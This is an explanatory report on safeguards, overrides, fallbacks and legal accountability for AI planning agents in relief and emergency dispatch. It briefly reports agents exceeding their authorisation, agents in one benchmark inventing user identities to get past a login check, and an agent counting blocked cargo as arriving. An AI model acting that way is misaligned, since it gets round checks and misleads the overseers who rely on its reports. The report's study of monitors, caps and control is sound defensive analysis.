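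*Don't blame me* (2026), another simulated drone experiment, put people under far more time pressure. Each participant watched ten short flight videos. When a situation became critical, a sound signaled that the participant was now in charge. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. In the last trial, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. The researchers made every action fail so they could study how responsible people feel after a bad outcome. The trial is also a fair example of a hollow override, in which a person formally takes control when no good choice is left.

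### The cost of stopping

Stopping an automated plan, the obvious response when people distrust it, can harm those waiting for food or an ambulance. They wait longer with every pause, even if the plan turns out to be sound. Many other machines, such as factory robots, can be stopped safely.

If a dispatch program picks an unsuitable crew for 2 calls in 100, and each mistake delays help by 15 minutes, the mistakes add 30 minutes of waiting per 100 calls. A dispatcher who took one minute to approve each choice and caught every mistake would prevent those 30 minutes but add 100. The checks may still be worthwhile, because a 15-minute delay can kill a patient in cardiac arrest, while most callers can wait an extra minute. Dispatchers can avoid most of the added waiting by sending the crew at once and checking the choice while it drives.

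When food deliveries go wrong, officials often have to decide how many to stop. Suppose 30 trucks carry 10 tonnes each and an officer learns that one has the wrong destination. If nobody corrects it, its load will reach the right town eight days late, a delay of 80 tonne-days. Holding all 30 trucks for two days to find it would cause a delay of 600 tonne-days. If the officer can tell which truck is affected, holding only that one for two days would cause a delay of 20 tonne-days. An agency that can only switch the whole system off has to choose between the delays of 80 and 600 tonne-days.

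Where a vehicle stops also matters. Engineers call the state a driverless vehicle should reach when it cannot continue a "minimal risk condition." For four years, Smith has pushed the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't count as fully driverless. A relief convoy has the same problem, since food is much safer in a guarded warehouse than on a road near a front line. The crash-call tool in New Orleans has a better fallback, because it returns unclear calls to the human queue.

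Stopping also takes time. Waymo ended its ride service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., and dispatchers were still calling the hotline until about 8. The company could refuse new passengers immediately, but cars already on the street had to find somewhere to park or drive back through the congestion. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive texted the mayor that all locations were clear and that her teams had cleared the reported ones before 7. In relief operations, an officer can quickly cancel trucks that haven't left, but those already on the road still need a destination, fuel and a driver who can be reached by phone.

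### What would make an override work?

Keeping spare operators is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive. To keep up with 2,000 requests an hour, the company in the queue example would need 67 operators, 42 more than it has. Filling one post around the clock takes about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so the extra posts would need about 176 people, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. Operators would also need to be rested, because someone at the end of a third double shift judges complicated plans poorly. Rest is harder to arrange during a flood response, which goes on for weeks, than during a blackout, which may last a day.

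It is easier to reduce the number of questions that vehicles send to people. Waymo says it can now mark a whole region as being without power, so that its cars send fewer requests about traffic lights that are out. It says a sudden rise in these requests now also sets off an internal alarm. One decision about the region can replace hundreds of separate answers, but a mistake in that decision would affect every car there.

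Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer, and that they could have pulled over on their own if regulators had not required a mobile connection. He has a point about the confirmation requests, which caused much of the trouble. Waymo didn't say in its blog post how often an assistant told a car not to go. If that almost never happened, the check was adding delay and little safety. But the evidence for trusting the cars more is mixed. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo's data show fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers have, but that a CNN investigation found that its cars also disrupt emergency responses.

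The changes have not ended such disruptions. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports new gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked for state standards for major events and emergencies. The changes were designed for traffic signals that have lost power, and may do little when crowds cause the disruption.

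Regulators have acted on parts of the problem. In August the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's updated safety plan after the company added procedures for protecting riders during disruptions (CPUC, 2026). Those procedures cover riders, whereas San Francisco had asked for emergency plans that companies would test in joint exercises with the city. Senator Markey asked the federal road safety agency to investigate remote assistance across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In November the state ordered Waymo off California's freeways over an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the hazard to encounters with construction zones, which are a separate matter from the blackout.

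Any remaining questions should go to people with information the software lacks. In a relief operation, these are often the driver and the local partner, who usually cannot change the plan. An agency could let the partner hold a delivery at the partner's warehouse, where the food is safe, while an officer checks the reason. A partner could misuse that power to keep food for its own area, so the officer would need to answer within hours. Headquarters could then reserve its few experienced planners for decisions that affect several towns, which a single driver knows little about.

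## Which safeguards can limit the harm of a bad plan?

An override helps only if somebody notices a bad plan in time. An agency can also keep an unproven system out of live operations, limit how much it can do in one step and prepare for its failure. These safeguards cost money or slow the work. Much of the evidence for them comes from aircraft, power grids and office software, because few people have tested them in relief operations.

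### Earning autonomy before use

Angelidis and colleagues, who concluded from twelve benchmarks that agents should only assist, also propose how agents that read satellite images after disasters could be given a larger role. Their autonomy ladder sets a standard of evidence for each of the five user roles from Feng and colleagues.

One safeguard is to set conditions for each of five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user is the operator, and the agent fetches images and must report when no suitable one exists. At the second, the agent drafts a flood map for an analyst to edit and marks where it is uncertain. At the third, the user is a consultant, and the agent runs a workflow of several steps. It must give consistent results on past disasters and decline tasks it cannot do. At the fourth, the agent prepares a finished map for the user to approve, and its results must already have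 agreed with those of analysts during live events. At the highest level, the agent acts without approval, which would be allowed only for minor jobs such as screening out cloudy images.

An agent climbs one rung at a time by passing through the stages below, and drops back if it later fails.

| Stage | What the agent works on | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Benchmark | Test tasks, some of which the data cannot answer | Stable results over repeated runs; declines when it should |
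| 2. Replay | Archived emergencies, with the images available at the time | Its maps match those analysts delivered, within the service's tolerance |
| 3. Shadow mode | Live emergencies, but nobody receives its output | Agreement with analysts holds across types of disaster |
| 4. Supervised use | Live emergencies, with the normal quality checks | Checkers reject little over a set period |
| 5. Conditional autonomy | Only sub-tasks whose errors are cheap and quick to detect | None; any drift ends the permission |

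The protocol is an untested proposal, and each emergency service would set its own pass marks. No agent has formally passed even the first stage, because no benchmark reports both reliability over repeated runs and correct refusals. San Diego launched its call agent a few minutes at a time while staff listened, which resembles the fourth stage, but it had no comparison to show how much harm this gradual, supervised launch prevented.

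Replay, which tests an agent on records of past emergencies, puts nobody at risk, but it works better for maps than for logistics. A tester can compare the agent's flood map with the one analysts made. The records of a food operation, however, show only what happened under the plan that staff chose. If the agent would have sent the trucks to another town, nobody knows whether they would have got through.

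The next event may also differ from past ones. *InvEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to write inventory rules, certifies new rules by replay and keeps a certified baseline rule to fall back on. The gap between replay and real use disappears when demand follows the same distribution in both. An agent that passed a replay of ten floods could still fail after an earthquake.

### How often is the agent right every time?

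The first stage needs a measure of stability. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of agents in jobs such as customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If each run succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, five in a row succeed 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent of the time. For one task with c successes in n runs, the estimate is

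pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. With six successes in eight runs, the estimate for k = 5 is 6/56, or 11 percent.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that evaluators have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because raising the overall success rate to the power k generally gives a different figure. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds at the others 60 percent of the time. Its average success rate is 80 percent, which raised to the fifth power gives 33 percent, but its pass^5 is 54 percent. All of its failures are in the second half of the tasks, which staff could keep doing themselves.

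An agent's average success rate does not show how consistently it succeeds on the same task. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of auditing tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69 percent of single runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded five times in a row 16 percent of the time, but the measured figure was 48 percent. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 both succeeded in 29 percent of single runs, yet GLM-5.2 succeeded in all eight runs on 16 percent of tasks and Kimi K3 on almost none. Although auditing differs from relief work, an agency choosing between two agents with the same average could face a similar difference.

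Repeated runs can also share a hidden condition. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that such runs tend to succeed or fail together, which raises pass^k above what independent runs with the same average success rate would give. Five tests on one morning with the same clean data are therefore weaker evidence than five tests on different days. Measuring pass^k also requires k times as many runs, and someone has to know the right answer to every task.

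### Limits on single actions

Once the system is live, other software can check each action before it takes effect. For example, a booking tool can block orders above a certain size or payments to unknown suppliers. Permissions can let an agent draft contracts and request prices but leave signing, paying and deleting records to a person. A useful way to decide which steps need a person is to ask whether staff could undo them the next morning.

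AI laboratories reported in 2026 that some of their agents had done things they were not authorised to do. A humanitarian agency therefore has to enforce permissions outside the model and not rely on the instructions given to it.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of such safeguards. One study checked 18 agent workflows before use and found that 55 percent broke a rule on human approval. The check takes less than a second for workflows of up to 5,000 steps, but it needs a workflow fixed in advance, whereas an agent that replans during a disaster writes new steps as it goes.

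Checks on actions as they happen are the most mature technique in the review, though they cover only single steps or short sequences. In one test on *τ-bench*, the checks blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents found other unsafe routes, such as making up user identities to get past a login check. A relief agent that cannot place one order for 500 tons might place ten orders for 50 tons each, so the limit should apply to the week's total.

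Blocking works better when the software offers a permitted alternative. In another study, a control that did this made GPT-5 comply fully with the rules and raised its usefulness score from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest rating for certainty, so these figures may change a lot.

Someone also has to write the rules correctly. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 percent of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. A program that enforces a mistranslated rule will approve bad plans, so staff should test the rules on cases where they already know the answer.

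### What a cap costs when the need is real

Budget caps steadied the Beer Game agents but could block purchases in a real emergency. A cap on how fast orders may grow only delays purchases, but that can still leave people hungry. Suppose an agency orders 100 tons of food a week, its software may order at most 1.5 times the previous week's amount, and an earthquake raises the need to 400 tons. The software could order only 150 tons in the first week after the earthquake and couldn't order the full 400 until the fourth.

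| Order after the earthquake | Largest order allowed | Weekly need | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 t | 400 t | 250 t |
| Second | 225 t | 400 t | 175 t |
| Third | 337.5 t | 400 t | 62.5 t |
| Fourth | 506 t | 400 t | None |

The fourth order is the first large enough to meet the need. By then the shortfall adds up to 487.5 tons, more than a week's food for everyone affected, even if every order arrives immediately. If the need rose tenfold, it would take six orders to reach the required size.

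If the report of the earthquake's effects is false, the same cap prevents 250 tons of needless purchases in the first week. The order is the same size whether the report is true or false, so someone needs other evidence to decide whether to lift the cap.

One way to authorise an exception to the agent's cap is to have a logistics officer request it and a second person confirm the need through a source the agent did not use, such as a call to the local partner. The exception covers a specified place and amount until an end date, after which the cap returns automatically. The agent should not have the password that lifts its cap.

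The agency can also approve some exceptions to the cap in advance. A declared disaster, or a forecast that crosses a set threshold, could raise the cap to five times the last order for two weeks. Advance approval matters most when one earthquake hits 40 towns, because 40 separate requests would form the kind of queue that stranded Waymo's cars. A reserve of about 490 tons near the towns would cover the whole shortfall in the example, though the agency would have to pay for it, store it and replace it before it spoils.

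### Handing control to something simpler

In runtime assurance, a monitor takes control from a complex system before the system breaks a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common design called Simplex, which has a high-performance controller that engineers may be unable to verify fully, a backup that they can verify, and a monitor that switches between them.

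The backup does not have to perform as well as the main controller. The advanced controller proposes actions but keeps control only while the monitor permits it, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes as separating capability from authority. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose complex main controller runs alongside a second one based on the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits.

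The safeguard with the best record is a system that pulls a fighter aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic climbs over 103 test flights without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Many systems of this kind do not intervene in safe situations, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which should help pilots trust them. By contrast, most of the alerts that Copenhagen's dispatchers saw were false.

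Relief operations have no backup as dependable as an aircraft's pulling up, because stopping a delivery also does harm. The backup could be a fixed schedule that staff have checked by hand, such as last month's rations sent by the usual road. The monitor has to switch to that schedule while it can still work. If a town eats 10 tons of food a day and delivery by the usual road takes six days, the monitor must switch before the town's stock falls to 60 tons, or to 80 tons with a two-day margin. If it switched at 30 tons, the town would run out of food three days before the first truck arrived.

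A monitor would catch an agent that keeps rerouting trucks, or one that counts blocked cargo as about to arrive, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in *STOCKTAKE*. The monitor would have to count only food that someone had seen in the warehouse. It would not help if the usual road had closed too.

### Drift and missing data

A stock monitor reacts late if the cause is a forecast that stopped matching events weeks ago. Drift detection looks for that earlier, by comparing new data with the data the model learned from or by comparing predictions with results. One simple method keeps a running total:

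Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − d)

Here eₜ is the day's forecast error and d is the error staff consider normal. If d is 8 percent and the alarm level is 20, daily errors of 15 percent trigger the alarm on the third day and daily errors of 10 percent trigger it on the tenth. A lower alarm level would trigger sooner but produce more false alarms. The method also needs actual results to compare with the forecasts, and a relief agency may get those late.

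*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) tested software that hands control of a simulated power grid from a learned controller to a conventional optimiser when conditions look unfamiliar. At one setting, it switched in 75.8 percent of test episodes and, in critical conditions, removed 94 percent of the gap in constraint costs, a measure of broken operating limits. A looser setting switched in 61.5 percent of episodes and removed 88 percent of the gap. Because the learned controller kept control in only a quarter to two-fifths of episodes, a relief agency with similar results might reasonably ask whether it needs the learned system at all.

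Sometimes the right response is to abstain, or give no answer. The most accurate model in the GeoBenchX tests rarely abstained, which is a reason not to leave the choice to the model alone. An ordinary program can reject an image that is older than the flood or too coarse to show a blocked road. Angelidis and colleagues list both problems among the reasons to abstain.

How sure an agent should be before it answers depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − D/L, where D is the harm from declining and L is the harm from a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong map wastes 40 hours of rescue work and an analyst can make a correct one in two hours. The agent should then answer only if it is more than 95 percent likely to be right. This rule is useful only if the agent's stated confidence can be trusted.

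### Paper, radio and people

A fallback plan has to work without the system it replaces. SECAmb's *CAD Outage Paper Working Procedure* (2023) sets one out for the ambulance service on England's south-east coast. A standby laptop in each control centre keeps a current list of calls. When computer-aided dispatch fails, staff print the list, and managers hand out cards with instructions for each role.

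Call-takers then write each call on a card, and runners carry the cards across the room. A "gate keeper" sends back any card without essentials such as the address or whether the patient is breathing. Dispatchers read the details to crews by radio.

All this takes many more people, so managers cancel training and office work to bring staff back into the room, and may suspend meal breaks. Volunteer responders on their way to a patient must turn back, so the service has fewer people to send while its own work is slower.

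A paper fallback can be overwhelmed when demand is high. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes how the service's dispatch software failed at half past midnight on the busiest night of the year. Staff switched to paper but could not keep up. The service declared a major incident, which under its plans let it ask neighbouring services for help, but they were busy too. Other agencies answered 494 of its calls.

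During a new year IT fault at London's ambulance service, some people waited up to seven hours for an ambulance, and one call went unanswered for nearly 25 minutes (BBC News, *IT fault led to new year London ambulance delays, report finds*). The service's review found that one patient who died might have had treatment delayed. An inquest heard that paramedics took almost 50 minutes to reach a man who died after a fall that night (Cooper, 2017, *Man dies after ambulance service computer crashes on New Year's Eve*).

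In April 2017 the same service deliberately switched to paper overnight to install an update. The update failed and staff stayed on paper until 1:30 p.m., yet the service measured no delays in answering calls or sending ambulances. It typically gets about 125 calls an hour between midnight and 6 a.m. and about 235 an hour after that, but on New Year's Day it regularly gets more than 400 an hour before 6 a.m. If the April day was typical, paper could handle an ordinary morning but failed at less than twice that load. Staff had also known about the April switch in advance.

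Returning to normal after the paper fallback also took longer than restoring the software. On New Year's Day the software was available again within 90 minutes, but staff needed another four hours to enter the paper records and return to normal.

Few services publish comparable figures. *Power outage takes out Victoria's Triple Zero dispatch software* (Davis, 2025) describes a power cut in October 2025 that left emergency operators in Victoria, Australia, working on paper until 4 a.m. The automatic backup failed to start, and dispatchers could not see which ambulance was nearest. The state's emergency minister told AAP that "all calls were responded to", which does not show how quickly. *Resilience of the Triple Zero service*, the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's outline of an audit planned for 2026–27, notes that the operator does not report response times for periods when its system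 has failed.

A relief agency's paper plan could be a printed list of warehouse stocks, partners' contacts and the next two weeks of deliveries. The list is little use if only headquarters can release food, so each warehouse manager would need standing authority to hand out a set amount from the reserve. Someone could use that authority to hide theft, so the agency would need to check for it with a later stock count. The plan also needs its own means of communication. *Blackout in Spain* reports that during the country's 2025 blackout, emergency medical services struggled to reach off-duty staff because they had no alert system independent of the commercial mobile networks.

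Staff lose manual skills when the software rarely fails. A New York fire official said in Fire Engineering's *Maintaining Manual Skills in CAD Operations* that people who work with such a reliable system "become sloppy manually". But he found it hard to justify more planned downtime, because if an emergency went badly during a drill, his department would have caused the delay. Oakland partly addresses this by requiring new dispatchers to demonstrate manual dispatching before they finish probation.

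Drills at quiet times can also make an organisation overconfident. London had run five planned test outages in 2014 and 2015, yet a review by NHS England found its plans not robust enough for a failure at the busiest time of the year. A service could safely test that load by playing a busy night's recorded calls to staff in a training room. A relief agency could have its planners spend a day in a calm month planning one district's deliveries by hand, then repeat the exercise with four times the need and half the trucks.

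## Who is accountable when an adaptive plan causes harm?

Suppose a relief agency lets a planning agent redirect trucks without asking first, while a duty officer watches. One evening, five trucks carrying 50 tons of food are driving to a village when the agent receives a message that the bridge ahead has collapsed. The agent sends the trucks to a town on another road. The bridge is intact, and the sender had confused it with one further south. By morning the agent has revised the plan six times. The latest version omits the village, which gets no food for nine days.

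People who ask who is accountable for this may mean three different things. The villagers may want the agency to explain why the trucks never came, to correct the decision by sending food, or to establish who is to blame and who must pay. An agency can do any one of these without the others. It could send food the next day without knowing why the trucks turned, or publish a full account and send no food. It could also dismiss the duty officer and give the villagers neither food nor an explanation.

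### Reconstructing the night

The plan was revised six times, and the second of the seven versions diverted the trucks. If the software keeps only the current plan, an investigator will find the seventh version, in which nothing looks wrong. The agency has to save the following records while the plans are changing.

| Record | What it settles in this case |
|---|---|
| Every input, with its source and time of arrival | Who sent the bridge message, and when a correction reached the agent |
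| Model version, instructions and tools | Whether a recent update had changed the agent's behaviour |
| Objective, weights and limits | How much the planner counted hunger in the village against delay or cost |
| All seven plans, and the actions each one set off | When the village dropped out, and why no later plan restored it |
| Approvals and notices, with what the officer saw and for how long | Whether the officer had a real chance to catch the error |
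| Overrides and requests to stop, including unanswered ones | Whether a driver or the local partner had objected |

The trucks left the road because of the second plan, but only the later plans explain why they never returned to it. By the time someone corrected the bridge report, the trucks may have been close enough to the town that turning round would have looked wasteful. Each new plan started from the situation the previous one had created, so a single mistake could have persisted through five reasonable revisions.

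Because a language-model agent may respond differently to the same inputs, the agency has to save what the agent wrote at the time. Investigators can still run the agent again to test what caused its decision. Suppose they run it 30 times with the bridge message and 30 times without it. If it diverts the trucks in 27 runs with the message and only 2 without, the message was very probably the cause. If it diverts them in about half the runs either way, the agent is unstable, and the investigators should ask why the agency let it direct trucks. The agent's own written reason is weaker evidence, because it may not match what the agent did.

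This test needs the exact model version, which the supplier may have changed or withdrawn by then. An agency can ask for logs and old versions in its contract, but Nhando (2026), in *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis*, argues that most vendor contracts were not written with AI in mind. Nhando presents a case from Victoria, Australia, as an example of AI use that leaves no audit trail. A child protection worker there used ChatGPT to draft a court report, which contained errors that played down the risks to the child. Investigators found that the worker may have used ChatGPT in up to 100 cases over a year.

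Saving every plan takes little storage. A planner that runs every ten minutes produces 52,560 plans a year, and at 100 kilobytes each they would fill about 5 gigabytes. Investigators mostly need places, times and cargo weights to explain why a convoy was diverted, so the log can leave out names and phone numbers, which would attract intruders.

### Who gets the blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap". People are normally blamed only for what they could foresee and control. If a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its makers and users may have been unable to foresee or control it, and blaming the machine achieves nothing. Nobody could then fairly answer for the harm.

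Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for harm involving an automated system tends to fall on the nearest operator, even when that person had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

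One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters, and the accident began when one of them clogged. A relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators shut off the emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Newspapers blamed human error. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems, wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

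Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but objects to treating their errors as the whole explanation, because other people had decided what the control room would display and whether to fix the filters. London's ambulance managers gave a similarly narrow explanation in 1992, when they blamed crews for misusing the new dispatch system.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had designed a job that required her to stay alert while a machine drove.

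The duty officer in the convoy case had even less chance to prevent the harm. If the agent sent 90 notices of changed plans during an eight-hour shift and each took ten minutes to check, checking them all would have taken 15 hours. Weeks earlier, a manager had assigned one officer to the shift and let the agent act on unconfirmed messages. Those decisions gave the manager more control over the outcome than anyone in the building had that night.

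This suggests that the agency can be held accountable despite the responsibility gap. It could foresee that the AI agent would sometimes miss a village, though not which one, and it chose to delegate the decision anyway. Courts treat employers in much the same way. A haulage firm can be liable when its driver hits someone, even though no manager could have predicted the crash.

If the planner misses 2 villages in 100 and staff working by hand used to miss 5, delegating was the better choice, and punishing the agency for it would encourage a return to the worse method. The agency can use this defence only if it measured both error rates. The people in the two missed villages are still hungry, so the agency owes them food even if it deserves no blame.

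The other qualification is that donors and partners sometimes introduce AI tools to organisations that had no say in selecting them, as Nhando notes. If a donor requires a small charity to use the donor's planner as a condition of funding, the donor bears much of the responsibility for delegating decisions to the software.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, and AI that dispatches or prioritises police, firefighters or medical aid. It also covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance.

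The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives draft examples of where the boundaries lie, and the table summarises those closest to the systems in this report.

| What the system does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
| Listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker classify the call | High-risk |
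| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | Outside the category |
| Predicts a wildfire's course and dispatches crews or clearly recommends where to send them | High-risk |
| Interprets weather risks to help a commander position crews in advance | In the category, but exempt |
| Forecasts disasters, with no link to dispatch | Outside the category |

By these examples, the Copenhagen program for detecting cardiac arrests would be high-risk, even though dispatchers made every decision. The two systems for positioning crews are harder to tell apart, because both advise staff. The Commission exempts one of them on the grounds that it only prepares an assessment, which analysts and the commander then evaluate and confirm. If they are too busy to do more than click "confirm", the system's assessment determines where the crews go. The exemption therefore depends on human checks that often fail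 under pressure.

The convoy planner would probably not be high-risk. A food convoy is hard to describe as an emergency first response service, and the planner chooses between places without judging whether any individual is eligible for help. A dispatch agent would be harder to exclude from the high-risk category. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines also cover linked actions by AI agents if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. A supplier could not easily avoid the rules by having one agent take the call, another set its priority and a third choose the ambulance.

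The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system "in a safe state". Under the law, they should also remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14 could help someone in the duty officer's position. If 90 notices a shift make effective oversight impossible, the officer can argue that the supplier or the employer failed to meet the requirement. But an employer could use the officer's appointment as evidence that oversight existed, and blame the officer for not exercising it. The staffing figures and the log of notices would be important evidence for either side.

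#### Later dates and an emergency exception

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)-postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The amendment took effect on 27 July, as the National Law Review reports. Systems already in use by the new date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A public ambulance service that installs a dispatch program in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. Suppliers replace the language models inside their agents every few months, and it is unclear when this would count as a significant change.

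A supplier must normally complete a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, before anyone uses the system. Article 46 adds an exception for emergencies. According to *Recital 130*, regulators may allow an unassessed system for exceptional reasons such as protecting life. Civil protection authorities may start using one before they get permission, as long as they request it during or soon after use.

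If the regulator refuses, Article 46 requires the authority to stop immediately and discard the system's outputs. Discarding a flood map would not undo an hour in which a district had no fire engine, and discarding the outputs completely could destroy evidence of how that happened. The exception is useful in a sudden flood, when a new tool might save lives, but it also allows people to start using the tool when conditions may be least like those in which it was tested.

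#### Explanations and complaints

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on most kinds of high-risk AI significantly affects them. Under *Article 86*, in the European Commission's edition, the organisation that used the AI must, if asked, clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A patient whose ambulance came late could use this right to learn that a program had ranked the call as minor. The right covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little effect until the classification rules apply in December 2027.

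Anyone who suspects a breach can also complain to the national regulator under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The regulator must take the complaint into account when it decides what to investigate. Neither article requires anyone to reverse the decision or pay compensation. Neither applies to the village if it is outside the EU, because the Act covers affected people only if they are in the EU.

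### Claims for compensation

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. To get compensation, an injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm such as an injury, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, a court can presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

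This would help a patient harmed by a dispatch program that mixed up two addresses, but it would help less if the program worked as designed and the ambulance service had set it to favour short journeys. The manufacturer could then argue that the software had no defect and that the service's settings caused the delay. The patient would have to sue the service under national law, which usually means proving fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

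The main US federal rules cover the government's own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21, which classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give affected people access to human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and senior AI officials can waive individual requirements if meeting them would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

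The memo's appeals provision goes further than Article 86 because the person can ask for a different decision as well as an explanation. FEMA would have to follow it when using AI to allocate relief after a hurricane, but it does not bind the county sheriffs and city call centres that have put AI on their phone lines.

Winning compensation from the US government for a relief decision is also difficult, because federal law protects it from claims over officials' policy judgements. In 2009 a federal appeals court relied on this protection to reject claims on behalf of three people who died in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. An official's choice between two towns looks like a policy judgement. It is less clear whether the government is also protected when a program acts on a false report about a bridge without any official seeing the report.

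### When the agency is the United Nations

If the agency that diverted the convoy is part of the UN, the villagers may have no court to go to. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN, including its World Food Programme, from all legal process unless the UN expressly waives its immunity. But Section 29 requires the UN to provide other ways to settle private disputes, such as claims for injury.

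Section 29 guarantees victims little, as the cholera outbreak in Haiti showed. The disease broke out in October 2010 near a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal, and investigators later linked it to sewage from the camp that had entered a river. Officially, nearly 10,000 people died. About 5,000 victims filed claims with the UN in 2011, but in 2013 the UN refused to consider the claims on the grounds that this would involve reviewing political and policy matters.

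The victims then sued in New York, arguing that the UN had lost its immunity by failing to provide the settlement process it had promised. In 2016 an appeals court ruled that the UN's immunity under the Convention does not depend on keeping that promise. That December, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised for the UN's role, and the UN proposed a US$400 million programme to fight cholera and help those affected. The UN accepted no legal liability, and donors provided only a small part of the money.

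The Haitians eventually got a credible explanation and some help, but no court ruled on their claims. The villagers would probably have an even weaker case. The UN treated a sewage leak as raising policy matters, and it could more plausibly say the same about a decision to send food to one place instead of another.

Agencies have a reasonable case for immunity. Without it, a governor could use the local courts to punish an agency whenever a convoy went to a rival's district, or a government at war could seize the agency's trucks. But the UN could keep its immunity in national courts and still give victims somewhere to complain by setting up an independent panel to hear their claims.

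Immunity also affects who takes the blame. The local charity that hands out WFP's food usually has no immunity. It did not choose the planner and could not change the route, but it may be the only organisation the villagers can sue. Its staff also have to explain the missing trucks to a hungry crowd.

### Promises to hear complaints

When the law gives people no claim, they depend on what aid organisations have promised. The UN system adopted principles for the ethical use of AI in 2022. Under these principles, people should have access to the reasons for AI-based decisions that affect their rights, humans or legal entities must remain responsible, and organisations should investigate harm. The principles do not create a body that could hear the villagers' appeal.

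The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a policy in 2024 that sets principles for its use of AI. Under its separate data protection rules, people can take complaints about their personal data to an independent commission. That could help someone whose record is wrong, but it would not help a village whose convoy was diverted, since a planner can divert a convoy without using anyone's personal data.

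The Core Humanitarian Standard, a voluntary code that many relief organisations follow, is the most specific of the three on complaints. Under its 2024 version, people should be able to report concerns and complaints safely and have them addressed. It covers the effects of any decision, with or without software, so the villagers would not have to prove that an AI diverted their food.

More is known about compliance with the Standard, because some organisations are independently audited against it and others assess themselves. The CHS Alliance, the network behind the Standard, has found in its reviews of the results that organisations score lowest on handling complaints. The UN principles and the Red Cross policy have no comparable system of outside audits. In the survey of aid workers described earlier, only about a fifth said their workplace had a formal AI policy.

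#### Reaching a person who can decide

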